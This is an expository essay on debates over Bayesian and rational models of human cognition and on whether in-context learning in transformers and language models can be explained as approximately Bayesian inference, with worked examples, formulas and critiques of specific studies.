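The comparison with behaviourism is only partly fair. Many Bayesian models attribute expectations to people, such as an expectation of slow movement, which a strict behaviourist would have avoided doing. The likeness is closer when the prior describes only the environment, not what people expect.

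Several Bayesian researchers protested that they had never rejected mechanism. Fernbach and Sloman (2011), in *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater*, say that Jones and Love's article misreads them and that this obscures its valid criticisms. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals*, agree that researchers should combine abstract analysis with limits on mental processes, but say that enlightened work mostly depends on the basic work that Jones and Love disparage. Chater and colleagues called Bayesian fundamentalism a product of the critics' imagination. But Bowers and Davis quote one example of it from Movellan and Nelson, who proposed in 2001 to set aside "endless debates" about the structure of the mind and study the problems that organisms solve. Bowers and Davis add that views this extreme are rare.

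Griffiths and colleagues defend a more moderate independence of rational models from mechanism. They imagine a physicist who models bird flight with aerodynamics and a biologist who models it with muscles and bones. Both models predict how birds fly, but a better fit for one is no reason to reject the other. The biologist's model should fit better, since the physicist's leaves out the quirks of real wings. The physicist's model should be compared with other accounts of what wings have to achieve, not with the biologist's model. Griffiths and colleagues also argue that even if scientists identified every process behind human behaviour, cognitive science would still have to explain why people have these processes and not others.

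The argument shows that the two models can both be true, but evidence about mechanism can still bear on a rational explanation. For example, evidence that memory traces would fade in the observed way in any environment would not change the optimal model's predictions, but it would undermine the model's explanation of forgetting.

Separating the levels also makes it easier to excuse failures. Oaksford and Chater's explanation of the Wason card task assumes that the properties on the cards are rare. Schroyens and Schaeken reviewed 65 experiments on a related task, in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from a rule, and found that the model fitted the results only if the properties were fairly common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people interpret a rule differently when someone asserts it than when someone offers it as a guess to test. They also said that one remaining failure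 might be due to the algorithm rather than the computational theory. Bowers and Davis ask how much credit the theory then deserves for its successes, since those might also depend on the algorithm.

### Matching the posterior and choosing rationally

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (2011), question whether the usual data support Bayesian models even when the fit is excellent. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a probability of 70% and answer B a probability of 30%. In many experiments about 70% of the responses would be A and about 30% would be B, and researchers would count this match with the posterior as a success. Eberhardt and Danks see a problem with that:

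1. A rational person who wants to be right chooses the more probable answer.
2. If everyone has the 70/30 posterior, everyone should therefore answer A.
3. Responses split roughly 70/30 instead.
4. So the match with the posterior doesn't show that people choose rationally, and it conflicts with the theory of choice that usually accompanies Bayes' rule.

Matching lowers accuracy. Someone who always answers A is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers A on 70% of occasions and B on the rest is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

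A person can also match probabilities without representing any, by following a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice that won and switches after one that lost. With two options, this means choosing whatever was correct last time. If A is correct on 70% of trials and B on the others, the person will choose A on 70% of trials. Bowers and Davis discuss a neural network that follows this rule.

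Griffiths and colleagues point out that matching how often an answer has earned a reward is easier than matching a posterior, which a person has to infer. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study, for example, the spread of the students' predictions resembled the Bayesian model's posterior. To explain such results, Griffiths and colleagues cite Vul and colleagues' proposal that people sample. According to this proposal, some mental process produces candidate answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and the person gives the first answer produced, or the most common of several. A person who samples doesn't know that the odds are 70/30 in favour of A, because if she did, she would just answer A.

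In the 70/30 case, the rule "take the majority of the samples" has these results:

| Samples | Responses that are A | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Three | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| Five | 83.7% | 63.5% |

Taking three samples instead of one adds only 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. If a correct answer earns 100 points and each sample deducts 2, one sample scores 56 on average, three score 55.4 and five score 53.5, so it is best to stop at one. If a correct answer earns 1,000 points, five samples easily beat one. The proposal therefore makes the testable prediction that people will choose A more consistently when more is at stake.

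The sampling reply shows that matching is compatible with a kind of rationality, but it changes the theory. The original model needed only a posterior, to which the new one adds a claim about mental processes and a penalty for each sample, which is a further free choice unless researchers measure it separately. Griffiths and colleagues mention that a version of win-stay, lose-shift can produce samples from a posterior, so the critics' mechanism and the sampling account may be more similar than they appear.

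A simpler possibility, which group data can't exclude, is that people hold different priors. A 70/30 split could arise because each person answers A 70% of the time, or because 70% of people always answer A and the rest always answer B. In the second case, everyone would be choosing rationally given their own priors, and nobody would be sampling. Asking the same people repeatedly would help distinguish these cases.

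### Optimal answers that no mind could compute

In the urn problem the reasoner checks each urn once, so twice as many urns take twice the work. In other problems, such as Griffiths and colleagues' example of smell, the work grows much faster. People can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, and any combination of them might be present. Ten possible odours give 1,024 combinations, but 100 give about 10³⁰, which would take a machine checking a billion a second about 40 trillion years.

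Checking every combination is a crude method, but computer scientists have shown that Bayesian inference in general belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most think that none exists. Iris van Rooij and colleagues use such results against rational models. In outline:

1. A rational model specifies the best response to every situation in some range.
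2. For many such models, no feasible method finds the best response throughout that range.
3. A mind can produce only what some feasible method can produce.
4. So people can't be giving the responses that these models specify.

Defenders of rational models commonly reply that these are only "as if" models, so the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant. In *Rational Analysis, Intractability, and the Prospects of "As If"-Explanations* (2018), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues examine several meanings of "as if" and find that none removes the problem. The argument applies to the answers people give, regardless of the mental process that produces them. Someone who gave the best response in every situation would need some method of finding it, and no feasible method can find it every time.

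A weaker as-if claim could still be true. People might match the optimal answers in the easy cases that fit into a laboratory session but not in others, and the model would then describe only the easy cases.

Griffiths and colleagues accept that exact solutions are intractable, and say that a match with the optimum should prompt a search for algorithms that find decent answers in reasonable time. Van Rooij and her colleagues have warned that approximation does not always help, because for some unrestricted problems even getting reliably close to the Bayesian answer is intractable. They propose restricting the range of situations. For example, if 100 odours fell into ten independent groups of ten, a reasoner could treat each group separately and check 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 combinations in all. A modeller who assumes such groups has made the problem feasible, but now needs evidence that odours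 fall into them. Resource-rational analysis, which limits the available strategies from the start, also needs evidence for those limits.

### Proposed settlements

In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017), Navarro and Perfors, now working with Sean Tauber and Mark Steyvers, proposed that many Bayesian models would do better without the assumption of optimality. They distinguish Bayesian models that set a standard of good performance from those that describe how people think. Researchers can infer a descriptive model's prior from people's behaviour, since they don't claim that the prior is correct. In the case of speed, they could infer what people expect from the errors they make, then test whether the same expectation predicts errors in a different task. Adjusting the prior to fit the data no longer looks like cheating, but the normative explanation is lost, because a descriptive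 model can show that people behave as though they expect slow movement without showing that they should expect it.

*Bayesian Reverse-Engineering Considered as a Research Strategy for Cognitive Science* (2016), by Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel, describes a strategy in which researchers start from the optimal solution, borrow algorithms from statistics and machine learning that might approximate it, and then look for evidence of those algorithms in minds and brains. The sampling proposal is an example of the second step. This strategy answers the complaint that rational models neglect mechanism, and it makes the models easier to refute because a proposed algorithm has testable consequences of its own. Zednik and Jäkel admit that the steps between levels are often improvised and that success isn't guaranteed. Many algorithms approximate the same solution, so starting from the optimum narrows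 the search but doesn't identify which algorithm minds and brains use.

Danielle Williams and Zoe Drayson, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Bayesian Cognitive Science* (2023), argue that the debate has run two distinctions together. A black-box model relates inputs to outputs, while a mechanistic model describes what happens between them. An instrumentalist treats a model as a useful device for prediction, while a realist holds that it describes something real. Philosophers have tended to pair black-box models with instrumentalism and mechanistic models with realism, but all four combinations are possible. They might look like this for the perception of speed:

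| | Instrumentalist reading | Realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | The slow prior is a convenient way to predict people's judgements | People do expect slow movement, whatever mechanism is responsible |
| Mechanistic model | Treating neurons as carriers of probabilities is a convenient way to predict their activity | Neurons do carry probabilities |

The table helps explain why talk of as-if models caused so much confusion. A researcher who declines to describe a mechanism may still be making a realist claim that needs evidence, as Anderson and Schooler did about the environment's influence on memory. A detailed description of a mechanism may also be only a convenient fiction.

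### What each side accepted

By the end of the 2012 exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Griffiths and colleagues agree that anyone who claims that people *are* optimal needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions. They also accept that modellers should test new predictions, and they say their approach starts with function but doesn't stop there. Fernbach and Sloman had already asked that Bayesian models meet the same empirical standards as other models.

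The disagreement about comparisons with rival models was mostly over how often and how well researchers had made them. Griffiths and colleagues list studies that did so, including one that tested Bayesian models of visual search against seven alternatives. Bowers and Davis say that such comparisons remain rare and often use weak alternatives.

The two sides did not settle whether knowing the best solution to a task adds anything to knowing a good one. Bowers and Davis expect optimal and adequate solutions to look alike in most tasks. They would be impressed by a Bayesian model that made a new prediction which existing rivals missed, but they think this seldom happens. Griffiths and colleagues suggest one such prediction, that if learning and memory work like Bayesian inference, information passed from person to person should gradually change until it reflects what people already expected.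 Researchers can test this with any material, and the result could bear on how languages evolve.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a good match explains. Griffiths and colleagues write that when the optimal solution matches human behaviour, we can say that the solution "may be why people act the way that they do". Bowers and Davis reply that another set of assumptions would often match equally well, and that process models can support stronger conclusions about why people act as they do, because these models include the algorithm's role.

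## A normative explanation of in-context learning, step by step

Critics of Bayesian models of the mind complained that researchers rarely checked the priors they used. Priors are easier to check with a small network, because the researchers generate the training data themselves and know exactly what there was to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues used this advantage to build a normative explanation of in-context learning with three adjustable numbers, and tested it on transformers they had trained from scratch on three tasks.

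### Three tasks and two predictors

All three set-ups have the same design. The researchers draw $D$ tasks at random from a broad distribution and keep them fixed throughout training. $D$ ranged from 4 to 4,096 in the main experiments. Every training sequence comes from these $D$ tasks, and $N$ counts the training steps.

In the urn set-up, a task is an urn with its own mix of 8, 12 or 16 ball types. The researchers chose each mix at random, with every possible mix equally likely. In linear regression, a task is a hidden list of multipliers. The network sees a list of numbers and then a total, made by multiplying each number by its hidden multiplier, adding the results, and adding a little noise. After several examples, it has to predict the total for a new list. In classification, a task is an item, again a list of numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees a series of items with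 noise added, each with its label. It then sees one of those items again with fresh noise and has to predict its label.

For each set-up, one can write down the memorising predictor, $M$, and the generalising predictor, $G$.

| Set-up | Memorising predictor $M$ | Generalising predictor $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Averages the training urns, weighting each by how well it fits the balls so far | Counts each ball type, adds one to every count, and divides by the new total |
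| Regression | Averages the training lists of multipliers, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far | Uses ridge regression, which looks for multipliers that fit the examples and penalises large ones |
| Classification | Compares the unlabelled item with every item in the training set and ignores the rest of the sequence | Compares the unlabelled item with the items in the sequence and favours the labels of the closest matches |

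Suppose each regression task has one multiplier and the training set contains just two tasks, with multipliers 1 and 3. Given many examples with a true multiplier of 1.6, $M$ settles on 1 and $G$ on about 1.6.

To see which predictor a network resembles, the researchers compute a relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

Here $h$ stands for the network's predictions and $d$ for the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 if the network matches $G$ exactly and 1 if it matches $M$. In all three set-ups, networks trained on a moderate number of tasks started near $G$ and moved towards $M$, as described earlier for urns. A network that resembled neither predictor could also score 0.5, so the researchers report the absolute distances as well.

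### From two assumptions to a formula

The explanation treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. An ideal learner would assign prior probabilities to $M$ and $G$ and update them as it saw the training sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues change this ideal learner in two ways to make it more like a real network.

They first assume that a network's loss falls as a power law:

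$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

$L(\infty)$ is the loss the network would eventually reach, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the loss approaches that level. Researchers have often found this pattern in large networks. The network learns less from later training steps than from earlier ones, so an ideal learner would need fewer than $N$ samples to learn as much as the network does in $N$ steps. Adding up the gains from each step gives an effective number of samples that grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

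They also assume that networks favour simple solutions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements the solution. A standard prior gives a solution the probability $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves it. They use $2^{-K^{\beta}}$ instead, because a program that is short on an ordinary computer may not be easy for a transformer to implement. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so they estimate it by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any data it needs, using four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. For $M$, the data include a table of every training task, so the complexity of $M$ grows with $D$, while that of $G$ does not.

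The formula then follows in three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of $M$ over $G$ equal the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio.
2. Each effective sample adds, on average, the difference between the two predictors' losses to the log odds.
3. The simplicity prior subtracts the extra complexity of $M$.

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

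- $\eta$ is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of $M$. It is zero when the odds are even.
- $\Delta L(D)$ is the average loss of $G$ on the training sequences minus that of $M$. It is almost always positive, because $M$ knows the training tasks.
- $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ is shorthand for $\log 2 \times (K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, the penalty on $M$ for its extra complexity.
- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the three free parameters. They set how quickly the returns from training diminish, how steeply complexity counts, and how many effective samples a given amount of training provides.

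The second step is less secure than it looks from the formula, because it also assumes that both predictors, $M$ and $G$, share one $\gamma$, whose value the researchers estimate from the networks' behaviour. In the derivation, $\gamma$ is $A$ divided by the loss of the predictor in question. If $M$ and $G$ each had a $\gamma$ based on their own loss, the losses would cancel and the first term of the formula would vanish.

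With invented values of 1 for $\gamma$, 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.1 for the loss difference and 20 for the complexity penalty, the formula gives $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 20$.

| Training steps | $\eta$ | Probability of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | under 0.01% |
| 32,400 | −2 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 44,100 | 1 | 73% |
| 48,400 | 2 | 88% |
| 90,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates, so the simpler predictor, $G$, is favoured even though $M$ fits the training data better. As training continues, evidence for $M$ accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to explain why a general ability appears and then fades. With more training tasks, $M$ is more complex and the switch from $G$ to $M$ comes later.

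To turn the odds into predictions, they average the two predictors:

$$h^{\text{pred}} = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

In the earlier two-urn example, after the draws red, red, red, blue, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of about 0.765 and the generalising predictor gives it 4/6, or about 0.667. If $\eta$ is 1, then $\sigma(\eta)$ is about 0.731, and the blended probability of red is 0.731 × 0.765 + 0.269 × 0.667, or about 0.738.

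The weight of 0.731 comes from training alone and stays fixed while the network reads a sequence. A fully Bayesian reasoner would keep revising it. Suppose twenty draws from the new urn discussed earlier, half of whose balls are red, give twelve reds and eight blues. That is about four times as probable under $G$'s prior as under $M$'s, so the reasoner would cut the weight on $M$ from 73% to 39%. Her estimate for red would be 67%, while the fixed blend would give 74%. The simplification does less harm on sequences from the training urns, where $M$'s prior is correct. The researchers fit the formula on those sequences and list the extension to new tasks as future work.

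### How well the formula fits

For each combination of set-up, network width, sequence length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks, one for each value of $D$, and recorded their predictions at many points in training. This gave a map of behaviour across $N$ and $D$. They made 72 such maps, fitted the three parameters to 80% of the points on each map, and held back the other 20% as a check.

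The formula fits the networks' predictions very well. In regression, it accounts for an average of 97% of the variance in those predictions. In classification, mean agreement is 0.92. In the urn set-up, the mean rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of values are ordered, is 0.97. The formula's probability for $M$ also correlates with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or above in all three set-ups, although the researchers did not fit it to those distances. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also blended candidate predictors but estimated the weights separately at every point, which would take over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

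The formula uses only three parameters per map, but the held-out points come from the same grid as the fitted ones. Predicting them shows that the formula can fill gaps in a map, which is easier than predicting a map for a new kind of network.

Wurgaft and colleagues also drew new predictions from the formula:

- **The shape of the switch.** The move from $G$ to $M$ should slow down as training goes on, and it should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. The networks' relative distances did follow such curves.
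- **A rapid change near the crossover.** Where the odds are close to even, a small change in training time or in the number of tasks should change behaviour a lot. The researchers confirmed this using S-shaped curves that they had already fitted to each run. Since any such curve changes quickly around its midpoint, this is the weakest of the three results.
- **The time of the switch.** Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the training time at which the odds are even:

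$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\text{complexity penalty}}{\gamma \times \text{loss difference}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented example, $N^{*}$ is (20/0.1)², or 40,000 steps. If more tasks double the complexity penalty and reduce the loss difference to 0.08, $N^{*}$ becomes (40/0.08)², or 250,000 steps. The switching time should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. If there are so many tasks that $M$ and $G$ make almost the same predictions, the loss difference approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

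Testing the last prediction required much longer training. The researchers trained a network with 256 urns for 2 million steps and one with 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The switching time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but in these two longest runs it departed from the predicted curve.

They also removed parts of the formula to test whether they were necessary. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted much too fast a switch to memorising, and without $\beta$, it penalised complexity much too severely. For example, if $M$ takes 1,000 bits and $G$ takes 900, the standard prior makes $G$ about 10³⁰ times as probable as $M$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, $G$ is only about three times as probable. So an ideal Bayesian learner with the standard simplicity prior does not behave like these networks. The formula succeeds only after the researchers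 weaken both the evidence and the prior by amounts estimated from the networks' behaviour.

These tests compare the formula only with reduced versions of itself. Carroll and colleagues derived odds of a similar form from different assumptions about learning, so a good fit alone can't show that the formula's two assumptions are right.

### Where the explanation falls short

At the start of training, the formula puts nearly all the weight on $G$, which wrongly implies that an untrained network can generalise perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore leave out the part of training before a blend of $M$ and $G$ describes the network reasonably well. They chose the cut-off by rule of thumb and made it stricter for regression than for the other two set-ups.

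One of the researchers' questions was why a network that can't yet memorise should learn the *true* process behind the data and not some other imperfect solution. With this exclusion, the formula compares only $M$ and $G$, so it can't explain why $G$ beats other simple solutions. A program that always gives the same answer is simpler than $G$, and a simplicity prior on its own would favour it. In regression, some networks do behave like that at first. The researchers reply that such alternatives soon predict the networks' behaviour poorly compared with $M$ and $G$. That justifies leaving them out of the later fits, but a full explanation would include them and derive why they disappear.

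Other tasks need more predictors. Park and colleagues found four in a task where each token depends on the one before, and Wurgaft and colleagues expect their framework to extend easily to that case. It may be harder to extend to the image-labelling task. In the later study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, the networks ended up with a hybrid strategy that used both the sequence and information stored in the weights. One strategy also helped another to emerge, whereas in the urn formula more weight on $M$ always means less on $G$.

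The compression measure has problems too. In three classification conditions, the networks memorised small training sets much more readily than the formula predicted. The compressed programs for $M$ and $G$ were about the same size, yet the networks behaved as though memorising a few items was far simpler than copying a label from the sequence. The researchers multiplied the code size of $G$ by five in those conditions, which they openly call a heuristic fix. The fit was then good, though still imperfect for some small training sets. Critics of Bayesian psychology objected to this kind of adjustment, and the need for it shows that file size is a poor guide to what is easy for a transformer.

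Finally, the formula implies that any network will eventually match $M$ completely if $M$ has the lower loss, but many networks stalled partway. In those runs, the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, was constant. When the researchers reduced it gradually, which is called annealing, some networks came much closer to the predicted path. They explain this with what they call a very rough parallel to a result about random search, where slow cooling helps a system settle on the best solution. But annealing was unreliable. In regression, it worked after a warm-up of 500 steps but failed after one of 5,000, and longer training could bring the stall back. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their assumptions do not cover this departure from the Bayesian optimum.

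### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference is older than the urn networks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) imagined training documents that each follow a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict the next word, a model must infer which concept the document follows. If a user later writes that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then adds Marie Curie's name, the model can infer the biography concept and continue with "Polish".

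If each example is half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the right concept by 1,024. But such a list of examples is unlike real text, since biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example supplies more information about the concept than the jumps take away.

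Their proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, which makes the model a memorising predictor in the terms used here. But in their experiments, larger networks were better at learning from context than smaller ones with the same training loss. A theory based only on the training distribution does not explain this difference.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a clearer failure of the exact-fit assumption in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on regression tasks with eight multipliers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data from the same tasks made the networks more like the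 memorising predictor, but above it, more data made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks had memorised the training tasks, but imprecisely because there were so many. They built a memorising predictor with a blurred prior and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better. The researchers called this learning "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. But ridge regression is itself the best Bayesian predictor for the wider population of tasks, so whether the learning counts as non-Bayesian depends on the choice of prior.

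Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that above the threshold a network only gets closer to generalising. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors at once but approached $M$ faster. Suppose $M$ and $G$ are 1 unit apart. A network that moves from 0.40 to 0.30 units from $G$, and from 0.90 to 0.75 units from $M$, is closer to both, yet its relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.275. The two papers' findings agree more than they seem to, because one used absolute distance and the other relative distance. The eventual turn away from $G$ is still a projection. Raventós and colleagues trained smaller networks for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and saw no such turn above the threshold.

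#### A test that does not depend on the prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that any prior would have to pass. It applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as draws from an urn with replacement. Given $n$ observations, a Bayesian reasoner's prediction for the next one should be the same as her prediction for any later one:

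$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

The martingale property means that a reasoner can't learn anything, on average, from data she has made up herself. After red, red, red, blue, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 4/6. Suppose we sample another draw from that prediction. It will be red with probability 4/6, which raises the probability of red to 5/7, or blue with probability 2/6, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7, which is 4/6 again. A reasoner who exaggerates the majority by squaring the counts doesn't have this property. She starts at 9/10, and one draw sampled from her own prediction raises her average to 91.6%, so she becomes more confident, on average, without any new evidence.

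A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, if the order of the data never affects a predictor's probabilities, the predictor is equivalent to a Bayesian one with some prior. The martingale property is necessary for this equivalence, so a predictor that violates it can't be Bayesian about such data, whatever its prior.

Falck and colleagues gave language models lists of 0s and 1s, lists of numbers from a bell curve, and a simple medical task in words, and had the models continue them. After 50 binary observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more values, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100 more. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the reported test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed in the medical task. For some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with extra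 data than it should. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian.

The models date from 2024 or earlier. The longer binary tests are also hard to interpret because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore concentrate on short continuations and ignore outliers. The bell-curve results, which come from fairly short continuations, are better evidence than the longer binary ones.

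A model trained on human text may be right to treat order as relevant. For example, people who type out coin flips avoid long runs, so a model trained on many such lists could reasonably use the order of earlier flips to predict the next one. It would fail the test even though its predictions suit the text it was trained on. The results count against the specific claim that the models treat these lists as draws whose order is irrelevant.

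The blend of $M$ and $G$ also narrowly fails the test. In the two-urn example with $\eta$ at 1, its probability for red is 73.83% before an imagined draw and averages 73.90% after it. It fails because the weight is fixed, and a reasoner who revised the weight after every ball would pass. A network could therefore follow Wurgaft and colleagues' formula exactly and still not be strictly Bayesian within a sequence.

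#### Averaging or choosing

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, suggest that language models may choose one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging several. They showed GPT-3.5 coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, heads, and asked whether the source was random. As the pattern continued, the model's answer went from confidently "random" to confidently "non-random" over a short stretch. Its continuations changed similarly, from random-looking flips to exact repetition of the pattern. They argue that averaging would produce a more gradual change.

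Averaging can also look abrupt, however. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, so ten flips can raise the pattern's weight from 3% to 97%. To tell averaging from choosing, one would have to look closely at the crossover, where an averaging model gives intermediate probabilities and a choosing model jumps. Bigelow and colleagues study changes within a sequence, which the urn formula doesn't cover because its weight changes only with training.

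### Can anyone refute "Bayesian under some assumptions"?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the question should be under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than simply whether it is. They cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and diminishing returns from training.

If the assumptions are left open, nothing could refute such a claim, which makes it an extreme case of the flexibility objection from psychology. Multiplying any next-token predictor's successive predictions gives a probability for every possible sequence. The predictions are then exactly what Bayes' rule gives for someone who believes that sequences come from that distribution. Even the reasoner who squares her counts follows Bayes' rule if she believes that the majority colour in the urn becomes more common with each draw.

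What the claim predicts therefore depends on the assumptions its supporters fix in advance. Xie and colleagues assumed that the prior was the distribution of the training data, and the high-diversity regression networks show that this can be wrong. Falck and colleagues assumed only that order is irrelevant, and several language models failed this test. The urn formula fixes the two predictors and how the odds change. It would count against the formula if a network moved from $M$ back to $G$ with further training on the same tasks, or if adding tasks made the switch come sooner. The stalled networks are a real failure, which annealing only partly repairs.

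The three parameters are harder to judge. Wurgaft and colleagues call diminishing returns and the preference for simplicity "computational constraints", but they estimate the strength of both from the behaviour they want to explain. One could check $\alpha$ independently by measuring the exponent of the network's loss curve during training, which $\alpha$ is supposed to equal. If the two values matched, $\alpha$ would no longer be a free parameter. The researchers have some indirect support for $\beta$. Its fitted value fell steadily as they made the networks wider, although nothing in the fitting procedure forced it to, and this makes sense if larger networks have less trouble with complex solutions.

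### A prediction from the training objective alone

Some normative explanations need no fitted parameters. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used only the next-token objective to derive the prediction, mentioned earlier, that language models favour common strings. They expected this effect even in tasks where the answer's frequency should make no difference.

Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters, and its processing of the list favours 29 over 30 by 60 to 40. If "30" is four times as common as "29" in text, the Bayesian posterior for 29 is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 4), or about 27%, and the model will probably answer 30. If its processing favoured 29 by 99 to 1, the posterior would be about 96% and the frequency of the numbers would hardly matter. The effect of frequency should therefore be large on tasks that are difficult for the model and small on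 easy ones.

GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time and lists of 29 letters 17% of the time, which fits this prediction. Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable series of words, although the decoding rule was the same.

These error rates are for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and don't show how well current models count. By the reasoning above, a model that counts more reliably should show a smaller gap between common and rare answers, so a smaller gap in newer models would not refute the explanation. A model that often miscounted but did equally well on common and rare numbers would be much stronger evidence against it.

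McCoy and colleagues' prediction is less precise than the urn formula because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Predicting a figure such as 17% would need further assumptions about how well GPT-4 reads a list. But the prediction specifies which mistakes to look for before anyone has tested a model, and nobody had to adjust it afterwards to fit the results. The effect could also have another cause, since a model may have seen more worked examples with 30 items than with 29 and so have had more practice at getting 30 right. One could separate the two explanations by training a small network on text in which "29" is common but lists of 29 items are rare.

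## Testing whether a network behaves as it does because it is optimal

Danks's demand for evidence that a system does X *because* X is optimal was very hard to meet for people, because nobody can raise a person again in a different world. For a small network, researchers can test the claim by experiment, for example by retraining the network to find out why it prefers "30" to "29".

### What researchers can know and change

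| | A person | A small research network | A commercial language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Psychologists infer it | The researchers write it down | Developers use several in turn and publish only some details |
| Training data | Psychologists sample the environment, as with headlines and e-mails | The researchers create it | Usually secret |
| Learning history | Includes evolution and happens once | The researchers can save a copy at any step | Outsiders rarely see earlier copies |
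| Repeated runs | Impossible | Cheap | Very expensive, even for the developer |
| Internals | Hard to observe and harder to alter | Open to reading and editing | Open only if the company releases the weights |

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) find brains and networks similar enough that they sort the tools for studying both under Marr's three levels. But the table shows that the researcher's advantage is mostly limited to small networks. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can often study a leading language model only through its behaviour, much as psychologists study people.

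Several objections from the psychology dispute are weaker for a small network. A researcher can't defend an optimality claim by adding feelings to the utility function, as happened with the goalkeepers, because the loss function existed before the behaviour did. A match with the optimum might still be accidental, as Anderson and Schooler conceded for memory, but researchers can test this by changing the environment and checking whether the match persists.

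A written objective doesn't make an intractable calculation feasible, and researchers still have to work out how to measure a network's limits and, as with the two urn predictors, which task to judge it on. For example, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave probabilities for related events that broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. GPT-4 fell short at reasoning about chance, but it may have been doing well at predicting text written by people who make those errors.

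### A retraining test for the urn network

We would have to change the shop owner's bus timetable or her customers to find out whether profit explained her closing time. Similarly, for a network, we would change the urns so that different predictions are best, train a new network from scratch, and see whether it makes those predictions.

Take the memorising predictor first. With two equally common urns, 20% and 80% red, it gives red a probability of 76% after red, red, red, blue. Now let the 20% urn supply nine-tenths of the training sequences. The odds in favour of the other urn fall from 16 to 1 to 16 to 9, and the best prediction falls to 58%. Simpler strategies would respond differently:

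| Strategy | Urns equally common | 20% urn supplies 90% of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predictor (optimal) | 76% | 58% |
| Remember both urns but ignore how common each is | 76% | 76% |
| Learn only the overall share of red balls | 50% | 26% |

The optimal prediction falls, but so does the prediction of a network that has learned only the overall share of red. The size of the change therefore matters as well as its direction.

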